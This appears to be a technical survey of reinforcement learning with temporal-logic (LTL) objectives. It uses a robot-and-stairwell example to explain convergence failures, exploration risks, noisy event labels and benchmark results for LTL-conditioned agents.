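An error in a trap's estimated value shrinks only by a factor of γ per sweep, while many other errors shrink faster. Suppose the stairwell's estimated value starts at 2. The robot never leaves the stairwell and never earns a reward there, so each sweep multiplies the estimate by γ. At γ = 0.9999, it takes about 6,900 sweeps to fall below 1, the value of parking at the dock under the two-factor scheme. Until then, falling down the stairs has a higher estimated value than docking.

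With sampled updates and a step size of 0.1, the same fall takes about 69,000 visits to the stairwell. If the step size on the *n*th visit is 1/n, the convergence theorem still holds, but the fall takes about 10^3010 visits, far more than any robot could make.

### A trap whose value can be anything

Setting γ = 1 outside accepting states removes the contraction there. The looping state in the example of Xuan and colleagues can stand for the stairwell, and the other two states for the hall and the dock. One action in the hall leads to the dock and the other to the stairwell, and the robot then stays where it is for ever. In the two-factor scheme, the values satisfy

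V(dock) = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B V(dock)

V(stairwell) = V(stairwell).

The first equation has one solution, 1, but the second reduces to *c* = *c*, which any value satisfies. The true value of the stairwell is 0, but if the learner has *c* = 2, it will choose the stairs. More training there won't help, because each update compares the value with itself and the error is always zero.

Xuan and colleagues require values to be zero in all rejecting bottom components. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation then has only one solution, the true values. Discounting by γ_B at accepting states determines the values there. From any other state outside a rejecting component, the process eventually reaches an accepting state or a rejecting component, so that state's value is determined too.

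Even so, repeated sweeps might fail to find that solution. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that they do find it if every value starts at zero. A rejecting component leads only to itself, so its values stay at zero. Elsewhere, a single sweep may leave the largest error unchanged, but several sweeps together reduce it. If there are *n* non-accepting states outside the rejecting components and no possible transition has a probability below ε, then every n + 1 sweeps multiply the largest error by at most

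1 − (1 − γ_B)εⁿ.

For the policy that leaves the office, uses the main corridor and leaves the dock again, *n* is 2 and ε is 0.5. With γ_B = 0.99, the bound guarantees that the error falls by a factor of 100 within about 5,500 sweeps, though it actually takes about 1,400. The bound grows quickly in larger buildings. If *n* were 20, it would be about ten billion sweeps.

The result covers a fixed policy and known transition probabilities. Xuan and Wang leave Q-learning to future work because every change of policy can create new rejecting components whose values may not be zero when they form.

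### When the policy changes during learning

*Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) gives an example, restated here for a robot. The robot can wait in the hall or enter a passage that leads to the dock or the stairwell with equal probability. The run ends in either place, and only the dock gives a reward. Waiting leaves the robot in the hall, so with γ = 1 the target for Q(wait) is the higher of Q(wait) and Q(enter). The true Q(enter) is 0.5, so any Q(wait) of at least 0.5 is a solution. If the learner settles on a value above 0.5, the robot waits forever.

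Starting the table at zero does not prevent this. Suppose the first attempts happen to succeed and raise Q(enter) to 0.75. The robot then waits a few times, which raises Q(wait) to 0.6. Later attempts bring Q(enter) back to 0.5, but Q(wait) stays at 0.6 because its update target is never below its current value.

Xuan and Wang's 2026 method avoids this for formulas that a finite run can satisfy, such as F dock. It works on one policy at a time:

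1. It learns discounted values for the policy. These are zero exactly in the states from which the policy never reaches the goal.
2. It fixes the value of those states at zero and learns undiscounted values for the others.
3. It changes an action only if another has a strictly higher value. A tie is not enough, so the robot never switches from "enter" to an equally valued "wait".

If the learner computes the values in these steps exactly, the method stops at an optimal policy after finitely many changes. In a test on a grid with traps, the product had 60 states. The best policy reached the goal with probability 0.780 but had a discounted value of only 0.017 at γ = 0.95. Another policy reached it with probability 0.675 and had a discounted value of 0.404, so ordinary discounted learning would have ranked it higher. The new method found the best policy after seven changes, using samples alone.

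In practice, the learner has to treat very small discounted values as zero, and the test used a cutoff of 0.001. At γ = 0.95, the value of a state more than 134 steps from the goal falls below this cutoff, even if the robot is certain to arrive. A larger γ keeps more distant states above the cutoff but slows the first step. The proof also requires the learner to store its values in a table and repeatedly visit every state outside the traps.

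Palasamudram and colleagues face the same problem when they compute upper bounds on the probability of success. The bounds start at 1, and in an end component away from the goal they can stay at 1 forever, because each update may just set a state's bound to its neighbour's. Their algorithm therefore merges each end component into one state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) instead considers environments without end components, which excludes a hall where the robot can wait.

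### How a network gives value to a trap

A network usually can't keep the stairwell's value at exactly zero while other values change, as a table can. The network's initial weights are random, so the stairwell starts with an arbitrary value. Even if the designer makes all the outputs zero at first, they won't stay at zero.

The smallest possible example has a single weight *w*. Suppose the dock has value *w* and the stairwell has value 1.2*w*, perhaps because the two places look alike on the robot's camera. At first *w* is zero and both values are right. Rewards at the dock then push *w* towards 1, which raises the stairwell's value to 1.2. With γ = 1, the error in stairwell updates is zero, so training ends with the stairwell rated above the dock.

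A γ slightly below one barely changes the result. With γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 and the same number of updates in both places, learning converges to the wrong values, with *w* settling at 0.9986 and the stairwell's value at about 1.198.

A larger network could represent both values correctly. But at γ = 0.99999, the error in a stairwell update is only 0.000012, and every update at the dock may raise the stairwell's value again. The designer can avoid the problem for known traps by ending the run when the robot falls and setting the value there to zero. This doesn't work for the office, which is a trap only under a policy that waits there.

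### When errors grow

The wrong values described so far are stable, but values can also grow without limit when a learner combines function approximation, *bootstrapping* and *off-policy* data. Bootstrapping means the learner uses its own estimates as targets. Off-policy data come from a different policy than the one whose values the learner is estimating. Q-learning with a network combines all three, since it estimates the values of the best policy while the robot explores.

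John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a simple example in 1996. In a version of it, the robot walks from the office to the hall, where each step ends the run with probability 0.01. There are no rewards, so all true values are zero. The learner has one weight *w* and values the office at *w* and the hall at 2*w*, so *w* = 0 is exactly right.

In each round, the learner computes a target for both places and picks the new weight *w′* that fits them best. The office's target is 2γw, and the hall's is 0.99 × 2γw. The learner therefore minimises

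(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 1.98γw)²,

which gives w′ = 1.192γw. At γ = 0.99, the weight grows by 18% per round. If it starts at 0.01, it is above 150,000 after 100 rounds. When the learner raises the office's value towards the hall's, it raises the hall's value too, and with it the next targets.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth. A table would update the two values separately, which would restore the contraction. A learner that used the rewards of complete runs as targets, instead of its own estimates, would set *w* to zero in the first round. The training is off-policy because it weights both places equally, while the robot spends 100 steps in the hall for every visit to the office. If the learner weighted the two errors in that proportion, *w* would shrink by about 1.7% per round.

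*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) uses weights of this kind to restore the contraction for a fixed policy, and its method also covers nonlinear approximators. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves convergence without such weights for chains whose long-run behaviour looks the same forwards and backwards, which excludes a process that can fall into a stairwell and never leave.

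Training can also diverge simply because the step size is too large. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an example with only one state and one action, so the data cannot be off-policy. With a step size of 0.5, each update overshoots and multiplies the weight by −4. A step size of 0.01 would multiply it by 0.9, and the weight would go to zero.

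### Bounded values can still be wrong

Recent theory rules out unlimited growth of the learned weights in some cases. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, study Q-learning with a linear approximator, which estimates values by multiplying fixed features of each state and action by the weights. During training, the agent favours actions with high estimates but gives every action some probability. They prove that the expected squared size of the weights eventually stays within a fixed bound. They prove convergence to the true values only when the estimates are stored in a table, so the linear learner's weights could keep moving within the bound for ever.

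The proof assumes that an agent acting at random can reach every state from every other state. The stairwell breaks this assumption unless there is a reset after each fall.

Mehta and Meyn (2026) show in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* that stronger guarantees need more structure. If the training policy is fixed in advance, even a learner with a single weight may have no solution, or an unstable one. If the training policy follows the current estimates, the weights stay bounded, but there can be two solutions, even when the approximator can represent the true values exactly. In one experiment, ten runs started from the same weights, and nine settled at one solution and one at the other.

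Older convergence results avoid this by making stronger assumptions. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo et al., 2008) gives conditions under which linear Q-learning converges with a fixed training policy. But Liu and colleagues point out that those conditions require the training policy to be close to optimal already.

Deep Q-learning usually adds two stabilisers. A *target network*, a slowly changing copy of the network, supplies the targets, and a *replay buffer* mixes old experience with new. Neither has a general convergence proof for neural networks. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues trained many variants of deep Q-networks on Atari games to see how often they diverge. They saw no values grow without limit, but in many runs the values rose above the highest possible return. This suggests that wrong but finite values are the more common problem.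 Their discount factor was 0.99, but liveness rewards often need one much closer to 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* notes that most algorithms for discounted values become less stable as the factor approaches 1.

### What policy gradients avoid

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so they never take the maximum of noisy value estimates. The most widely used one, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy in small steps and learns from recent runs of the current policy, so its data are nearly on-policy. PPO usually still trains a second network to estimate values, and that network bootstraps.

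Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, explain why policy gradients help at γ = 1, where waiting and going may have equal values even if those values are exact. Policy gradients use policies that give every action a positive probability, so the policy cannot wait forever if going leads to the goal. All these policies share the same bottom components, so changing the probabilities during training cannot create new traps, which were the obstacle for Xuan and Wang.

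Lee and Ryu prove convergence for two policy-gradient methods, but only for finite environments and policies that store a separate probability for each action in each state. They also assume that total rewards are finite under every policy, which holds if the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and the run then ends.

Even in this setting, the gradient may not favour reaching the dock sooner. If the robot goes to the dock with probability *p* at each step, it gets there with probability one for every *p* above zero. With γ = 1, a robot with *p* = 0.000001 therefore has the same value as one that goes at once, and the gradient is zero. Training runs of limited length do favour a larger *p*, because slow robots often run out of time.

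For networks, the usual guarantee is weaker. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds penalties for violating LTL formulas to PPO and proves that training approaches *first-order stationarity*, where small changes to the weights no longer improve the objective much. This can also be true of a very bad policy. Suppose a single weight θ sets the probability of going, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.000001, the gradient with respect to θ is about 0.0001, so the policy is almost stationary. But its value is about 0.0001, while the best possible value is 1.

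### Theorems for LTL with function approximation

As of December 2026, no theorem appears to guarantee convergence to an optimal policy, or a usable number of samples, for general LTL objectives with linear or neural function approximation. In February 2026, Shao called guarantees for LTL in continuous state and action spaces an open problem. Palasamudram and colleagues describe guarantees in the limit as largely unexplored even for finite environments. Le and colleagues' method provides such a guarantee, but it relies on PAC algorithms for discounted rewards in finite environments.

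The nearest results concern average rewards, where the equations never have a unique solution. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) explains that adding the same constant to all values gives another solution. This is harmless because the ranking of actions stays the same. The stairwell's arbitrary *c* did harm because it raised the value of one place and not the others. If a policy can end up in either of two bottom components, each component can have its own constant, which causes the same problem as *c*.

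Most theorems exclude this by assumption. *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) proves that average-reward value estimates converge under an *ergodicity* assumption, meaning that the process keeps returning to every state. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* comes closest to LTL. It proves convergence for absolute liveness in finite environments, but requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. Adding the automaton can remove this property even if the environment has it, because if the automaton can never return to an earlier state, neither can the product of the two. The paper constructs reward machines that keep the product connected. It also extends the result to *weakly communicating* environments, which may have additional states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

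*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) bounds regret for average rewards with constraints in *linear* environments, not just tabular ones. In a linear environment, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. The environment stays linear when a deterministic automaton is added, because the learner can use a separate copy of the features for each automaton state. The main obstacle to applying the theorem is therefore the stairwell rather than the automaton's memory, because a weakly communicating environment cannot contain both a stairwell that the robot never leaves and a separate loop through the dock. According to the paper, its argument relies on a policy with a single bottom component that covers the states that matter, and such a policy may not exist in more general environments.

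*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) addresses environments with several bottom components. But a policy gradient for average rewards does not yet give an LTL guarantee for a neural-network policy. That would also require a faithful translation of the formula into average rewards and a proof that training does not stop at a bad stationary point.

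## Random actions, traps and misread events

A trained policy very close to the best one may still have a very different probability of satisfying the formula. Discounted reward changes gradually with the action probabilities, but the probability of meeting a requirement over an infinite run can jump because it depends on which transitions are possible.

### Small changes, large jumps

Suppose the robot always leaves the office and the dock. In the hall, it takes the narrow passage with probability *q* and the main corridor otherwise. If *q* = 0, it meets its orders with probability one. If *q* = 0.000001, it rarely takes the passage, but over an endless run one of those trips will end in the stairwell, so the probability of meeting its orders is zero.

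The probability of satisfying GF dock alone can jump in the opposite direction, from 0 to 1. Suppose the floor has no stairs, and at each step the robot moves from the hall to the dock with probability *p* and otherwise waits. It never docks if *p* = 0, but it docks infinitely often with probability one for every *p* above zero.

Both jumps occur where an action's probability reaches zero, because this changes which transitions are possible and therefore changes the bottom components. While the possible transitions stay the same, the probability of success changes continuously, but a small change in the action probabilities can still change it a lot. Suppose a robot nearly always waits in the hall, but at each step has a chance of 0.000001 of going to the dock, where it parks for good, and the same chance of falling down the stairs. It succeeds with probability 0.5. If the chance of going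 to the dock rises to 0.000009, the robot succeeds with probability 0.9, although its behaviour has changed in fewer than one step in 100,000.

Small errors in a model of the environment can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues give this as the intuition behind their impossibility theorem.

### Docking by accident

A policy network usually ends in a *softmax* layer, which turns a score z_a for each action *a* into a probability:

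P(a) = e^(z_a) / (sum of e^(z_b) over all actions b).

A softmax policy gives every action a probability above zero, so it eventually tries every action in every state. However, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to zero when an action's score is more than about 100 below the best one.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, remark that any policy of this kind satisfies the formula with probability one inside an accepting end component. A policy that tries every action visits every state in the component infinitely often, including the dock. This argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies to a network with random initial weights as well as a trained one.

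The argument needs two conditions. First, no available action can lead out of the component, because the policy would eventually take it. Second, the probability of each action must stay above some fixed positive level. If the robot's chance of going to the dock is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the chance is always positive, but the robot has an even chance of never going. A network with fixed weights that sees only the present state of a finite environment meets the second condition, but a policy whose random exploration fades over time may not.

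Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee allows very long waits. Suppose the dock is ten steps away, the robot takes the right action with probability *p* at each step, and any mistake sends it back to the start. The average time to reach the dock is

1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p¹⁰ steps.

| Probability of the right action | Average steps per visit | Probability of GF dock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11 | 1 |
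| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2,046 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 billion | 1 |

At one step per second, the robot in the last row docks about once in 350 years.

Anand and colleagues also found that visits can be very rare. They measured how often a robot trained to collect reward on grids 5 to 13 cells wide visited a second region that its training had ignored. Across 383 grids, with 100,000 steps on each, the frequency stayed very low however many random actions they mixed into the policy, because those actions made the robot wander over the whole grid. Even on an empty 13-by-13 grid, a robot that moves entirely at random spends only 1/169 of its time in any one cell. The robot visited the region far more often when a run-time shield steered it there.

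### Falling by accident

If the floor has a stairwell, the argument used to prove that the robot will visit the dock can also be used to prove that it will fall. A policy that tries every action sometimes takes the narrow passage, so the robot can reach the stairwell from anywhere on the floor. Because the robot cannot leave the stairwell, this is the only bottom component. The robot therefore satisfies its specification with probability zero, however well the network has learned.

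If each step carries a chance of at least δ of an irreversible fall, the robot survives N steps with probability at most

(1 − δ)^N.

If δ, the robot's chance of falling at each step, stays at 0.0001, the robot has about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps and a 0.005% chance of surviving 100,000. To survive ten years at one step per second with probability 0.99, it needs a δ below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If the dangerous action always caused a fall, its logit would have to be about 24 below that of the best action to keep δ that low.

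Training does little to push the score that low. Suppose the robot earns a steady reward until it falls and nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.99, a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step reduces the discounted reward by only about 0.01%. PPO training often includes an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for spreading probability over several actions, which pushes the score up.

The risk matters far less if the task ends. Suppose the robot takes the narrow passage with probability 0.001 and the main corridor otherwise. It succeeds with probability 0.9998 if it has to reach the dock only once, but if it has to keep returning, it eventually falls, after an average of about 5,600 completed trips.

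### Taking the most likely action

Engineers often sample actions from the network's probabilities during training, but have the finished robot always take the most likely action. This makes the policy deterministic and can reverse either result. If the network gives the narrow passage a probability of 0.001, the finished robot never uses it, and its probability of meeting the orders can rise from zero to one. If the network gives going to the dock 0.49 and waiting 0.51, a robot that samples its actions goes after about two steps on average, but the finished robot waits forever.

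Always taking the most likely action, instead of sampling, can also create loops across several states. Suppose the network's most likely action in the office is to leave for the hall, and its probabilities in the hall are 0.4 for returning to the office, 0.35 for the main corridor and 0.25 for the narrow passage. The two routes to the dock have a combined probability of 0.6, but returning to the office is the most likely single action, so the robot moves back and forth between the hall and the office for ever.

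Another kind of loop arises when the network cannot tell two places apart. Suppose the dock is in the middle of a corridor whose ends look identical. A deterministic network without memory picks the same direction at both ends, so at one end the robot pushes against the wall forever. A network that picks directions at random gets the robot to the dock from either end.

A compromise is to keep the random choice but divide all scores by a *temperature* T below one before applying the softmax. At T = 0.25, odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1 to a trillion, while odds of 49 to 51 only become about 46 to 54. Close choices stay random and rare actions almost disappear, including any that the robot needs. A robot that can fall will still fall eventually at any T above zero.

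A check or test therefore has to choose actions by the same rule as the robot in service, though the training data can come from a different policy. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, for example, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a small mining task with 20% random actions but evaluated them with none.

### Misreading the dock

All these results assume that the robot's software knows which events have occurred. A *labelling function* supplies this information by mapping what happens in the environment to the basic facts in the formula, such as "dock". According to *PlatoLTL* (2026), most work on LTL-guided reinforcement learning assumes that the labels are correct. If a neural network produces the labels from camera images, some will be wrong, and the software may track the wrong automaton state.

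The harm done by a misread event depends on the automaton. Under the robot's orders, a false "dock" reading puts the automaton in *docked*, and the next correct reading returns it to *away*. A false "stairwell" reading puts it in *fallen* permanently. For F dock, one false "dock" reading marks the task as complete, so the robot may stop trying. If such a reading occurs with probability 0.001 at each step, the chance of at least one within 1,000 steps is 63%.

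Errors that recur in the same place are more serious. Suppose the network always mistakes a poster in the hall for the dock. A robot that stands in front of the poster then keeps the tracked automaton in its accepting state, and if the same labels determine the reward, the robot also collects the reward for docking. The policy would pass an exhaustive check based on these labels, because the check proves only that the label "dock" will keep occurring.

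### Estimating the automaton's state

Li and colleagues prove that learning with uncertain labels is equivalent to a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent does not see the whole state. The hidden part includes the state of the reward machine. They compared three ways of estimating it, using these tasks among others:

- A mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite.
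- A vehicle has to fetch a package and return home without running a red light, which its camera cannot see when it reverses.
- A cleaning robot has to make sure that three kitchen chores are done. Each is already done at the start with probability 1/3, but the robot can see this only from inside the kitchen.

| Method | How it estimates the machine's state | Mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
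| Naive | Treats the likeliest reading as true | Digs up pyrite and leaves | Reverses through red lights | Does the chores |
| Independent belief updating | Keeps a probability for each state and treats every reading as new evidence | Digs repeatedly in the same spots | Waits for green | Stays outside |
| Temporal dependency modelling | Uses the history to correct for related readings | Digs in several places | Waits for green | Does the chores |

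The naive method treats the more likely reading of each event as certain. In the mine, one cell of pyrite has an estimated 0.6 chance of containing gold, so the method records gold as soon as the robot digs there. At the traffic light, the chance of red is usually below one half, so the method records no violation when the vehicle reverses through. Each estimate builds on the last, so an early error carries forward. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an earlier version of the work, warns that the tracked state may rapidly diverge from reality.

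Independent belief updating tracks uncertainty but counts the same evidence many times. If a cell has a 0.3 chance of containing gold, the estimated chance of having found some after *k* digs in that cell is 1 − 0.7^k. After ten digs this is 0.97, though the true chance is still 0.3. In the kitchen task, while the robot is still outside, the estimated probability that a given chore is done after *t* steps is 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps, this gives a probability of about 0.95 that all three chores are done, while the true figure is 1/27, or about 0.04. A policy that responds sensibly to this estimate doesn't send the robot into the kitchen, so the chores never get done.

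The method also cannot correct some mistakes. If a machine state has no exit, the probability assigned to it can never fall, even when a later observation shows that the machine is not in that state. Li and colleagues use such a case to show that the method can fail in partially observable environments even with the best possible estimates of each event.

Temporal dependency modelling does not have this limitation in principle. In the image-based and robotics tasks, it uses a recurrent network to predict the machine's state from the history. Over eight runs per environment, agents using this method performed about as well as agents given the true labels. But the network must be trained on examples of the true machine state, and Li and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes of these in each environment except the small mining task. The network also works for only one reward machine, and it may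 predict poorly after transitions that are rare in its training data.

### How much noise a task can stand

A sensor that is nearly always right can still give weak evidence of a rare event. In an example from Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, a sensor for coffee machines is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there. Coffee machines occupy 2 of the 108 cells in a grid. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a positive reading is correct is

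(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

If the robot stays in the cell and gets the same reading twice more, independent updating raises this to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the robot has no new information. Parac and colleagues report that the problem had little effect in their experiments.

Parac and colleagues' method learns the reward machine from noisy readings and gives the policy a probability for each machine state. They tested it with readings that were correct with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. At 0.8, agents did well on tasks that required visiting up to three places in order, did less well with four, and failed badly with five. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of error-free examples. At this noise level, the chance of reading five required events correctly in a row is only about 0.33.

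A correct machine does not solve the problem either. When Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, agents with a correct, handwritten machine still fell short of the best performance. In another test, with noise on every sensor, the handwritten machine did worse than a learned one. At each step it had a small chance of wrongly registering the task as complete, and over a whole episode this became likely enough to end some runs early.

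In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) detect events with a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Their estimate of the machine's state accounts for how often the model misses or falsely detects each event. It also uses physical constraints, such as a drawer having to be unlocked before it can open, so that a false "drawer open" reading cannot mark the task as complete too early. In three environments, the method succeeded more often than earlier methods that derive rewards from vision-language models. But the update formula treats errors at successive steps as independent, so if the model always misreads a scene, the estimate can become increasingly confident in the wrong state.

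Li et al. and Parac et al. tested only tasks that end. On an endless task, random misreadings at any fixed rate occur infinitely often, so the robot has to be able to recover from every one.

### Which requirements tolerate small errors

Suppose the labels are correct again, and the robot nearly always takes the right action but takes each of the other actions with a small fixed probability. The table gives the robot's probability of meeting several requirements, with and without a stairwell on the floor.

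| Requirement | No stairwell | Stairwell |
|---|---|---|
| F dock | 1 | close to 1 |
| GF dock | 1 | 0 |
| FG dock | 0 | 0 |
| GF dock ∧ G ¬stairwell | 1 | 0 |
| Dock at least once in every 200 steps, for ever | 0 | 0 |

GF dock still holds despite random errors if the robot can undo every mistake. Suppose some good policy can reach the dock from every state, and the actual policy always gives the good policy's action a positive probability. The dock then remains reachable from everywhere, so every bottom component contains it. Many robots can meet this condition. Anand and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume a robot can fulfil its liveness requirements from any safe place, because most robots can retrace their path. But if a deterministic policy picks the wrong action in even one state, the robot may get stuck there.

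Some liveness properties fail even when the robot can undo its mistakes. FG dock fails because a robot that leaves the dock with any fixed positive probability will leave infinitely often. The repeated deadline fails even without a stairwell, as it did when people could block the main corridor.

If a robot must keep returning to the dock (GF dock) and never enter the stairwell (G ¬stairwell), and some errors are irreversible, it must give the dangerous actions zero probability in every state it can reach. A small positive probability only delays the fall, though the delay may be enough for a robot with a limited working life. If the chance of a fall is one in a billion per step, a robot taken out of service after a million steps has a 99.9% chance of never falling.

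## What trained networks achieve in tests

Researchers have trained neural networks on temporal-logic tasks since at least 2018, when Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening combined automata with neural fitted Q-iteration, a method that repeatedly refits a network to a stored batch of experience. They used a separate network for each automaton state. In 2023, Cameron Voloshin and colleagues introduced eventual discounting, which discounts only at accepting states. In 2024, Ameesh Shah and colleagues proposed cycle experience replay, which also rewards partial progress around an accepting cycle of the automaton. Each of these methods trains for one formula. Other researchers have trained single networks that can follow many formulas, including some absent from training, and two benchmarks from 2026 compare such networks.

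### One network for many formulas

LTL2Action (2021) gives the network the formula, encoded as a tree of operators. After every step, the agent rewrites the formula into what it still has to do, so "visit the office and then the dock" becomes "visit the dock" once the robot has been to the office. The task is complete when the formula reduces to "true". In *JAXOLOTL*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) point out that this works only for formulas that a finite number of steps can settle. GF dock isn't one of them, because it still has to be satisfied after every step, whether or not the robot is at the dock. The agent would never receive a signal of success, so LTL2Action can't handle such tasks.

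Later agents use a Büchi automaton instead. *DeepLTL* searches the automaton for paths into an accepting cycle and turns each path into a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid. For a robot that delivers parcels forever, the sequence would be "reach the office, reach the dock", repeated endlessly, avoiding the stairwell throughout. The network can't take an endless sequence as input, so the agent includes only a fixed number of repeats. Training uses random finite sequences and no formulas, with a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something that should be avoided. In use, the agent follows the sequence with the highest estimated value and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state, so it carries out an endless task as a series of finite ones.

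GCRL-LTL (2023) trains a policy only to reach one kind of place at a time, and searches the automaton to plan the order in which to visit them. To avoid a place, it uses a rule of thumb that blocks the action leading most directly there.

In *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), Guo, Işık and colleagues argue that an agent copes better with new formulas if it sees only its current subgoal. Their agent, GenZ-LTL, receives one thing to reach and a set of things to avoid, and it treats avoiding them as a hard constraint. Where the sensors allow it, the agent combines distances to the target colour into a "reach" reading and distances to all forbidden colours into a single "avoid" reading, so the network doesn't have to learn each colour separately. GenZ-LTL also switches to another subgoal if it doesn't reach the current one within a time limit. Without such a rule, an agent could pursue an unreachable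 subgoal for ever even though it could satisfy the formula in another way.

Three newer agents date from 2026. SemLTL labels each automaton state with features that encode what remains of the formula, so the network receives the same input for equivalent states of different automata. Unlike DeepLTL, it trains directly on endless tasks. StructLTL uses sequences like DeepLTL's but describes each step with a Boolean formula, such as "carrying a crate and inside region A". PlatoLTL treats the basic facts as predicates with parameters, so the network can respond to symbols that were absent from training. Neither benchmark includes PlatoLTL.

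### Success rates and completed rounds

Earlier comparisons used different code, environments and tasks for different agents. Jackermeier and colleagues rewrote six agents in one piece of software and tested them on the same formulas in four simulated environments:

- *LetterWorld* is a grid of 49 cells with twelve letters, each in two cells.
- *ZoneEnv* is a floor with eight coloured circles, on which a small robot drives around.
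- *FrankaZoneEnv* has a seven-jointed robot arm that moves its gripper through coloured spheres.
- *Warehouse* has a robot that carries vases and crates between regions.

For every agent and environment, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points and ran each network for 512 episodes per formula. The table below gives the share of episodes in which the agents completed finite tasks, with 95% confidence intervals across the ten networks. A dash means the agent's design doesn't fit the environment.

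| Agent | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.09 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.27 | – |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.17 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
| GenZ-LTL, merged readings | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | – |
| GenZ-LTL, full readings | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.22 | 0.84 ± 0.12 |
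| SemLTL | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.04 |
| StructLTL | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |

GenZ-LTL almost always succeeds when it can merge its readings, but its success rate on the arm falls from 1.00 to 0.45 without merging. StructLTL does best overall among the agents that don't need to merge readings. Some of the intervals are very wide. GCRL-LTL's ± 0.27 on the arm, for example, implies a standard deviation of about 0.38 between networks that differ only in their random starting points, so some of them must have learned the task far better than others.

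A test cannot directly measure a success rate for an endless task, so Jackermeier and colleagues count how many times the agent completes an accepting cycle of the automaton within a fixed number of steps (75 in LetterWorld, 1,000 for the arm and the warehouse). Their "again and again" tasks require the agent to keep visiting several places, and their "eventually always" tasks require it to reach a condition and then maintain it.

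| Agent | LetterWorld, again and again | ZoneEnv, again and again | Arm, again and again | Warehouse, again and again | ZoneEnv, eventually always | Warehouse, eventually always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 8.0 ± 0.1 | 5.7 ± 0.1 | 8.1 ± 5.9 | – | 30.2 ± 3.3 | – |
| DeepLTL | 5.3 ± 0.2 | 3.0 ± 0.3 | 4.8 ± 3.3 | 2.6 ± 0.3 | 540.1 ± 48.0 | 618.1 ± 118.7 |
| GenZ-LTL, merged readings | 8.2 ± 0.0 | 6.5 ± 0.2 | 35.0 ± 0.6 | – | 492.0 ± 50.6 | – |
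| GenZ-LTL, full readings | 5.6 ± 0.0 | 5.0 ± 0.1 | 5.1 ± 3.6 | 2.2 ± 0.7 | 321.6 ± 59.2 | 102.6 ± 24.8 |
| SemLTL | 4.2 ± 0.1 | 2.6 ± 0.1 | 13.6 ± 1.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 532.9 ± 36.6 | 673.5 ± 30.9 |
| StructLTL | 5.5 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 15.3 ± 0.4 | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 572.7 ± 47.7 | 809.9 ± 30.4 |

A policy can do well on finite tasks and still fail on endless ones. In the warehouse, SemLTL completed 83% of the finite tasks, slightly more than DeepLTL. But on the tasks that must be repeated indefinitely, it averaged only 0.2 rounds in 1,000 steps, so at least four in five episodes ended without a complete round.

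All six agents received correct labels from the simulator, so these figures leave out the effect of misread events.

### Planning beyond the next subgoal

An agent that sees only its next subgoal can make an irreversible mistake. In one of Jackermeier and colleagues' tests, the agent's first step takes it onto one of two one-way conveyor belts. It then has to visit a list of places in order, and the choice of belt affects only whether it can reach the last one. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL choose a belt based only on the first place, so they succeed half the time when the list has two or more places. The agents that read the whole task mostly kept high success rates with up to 32 places.

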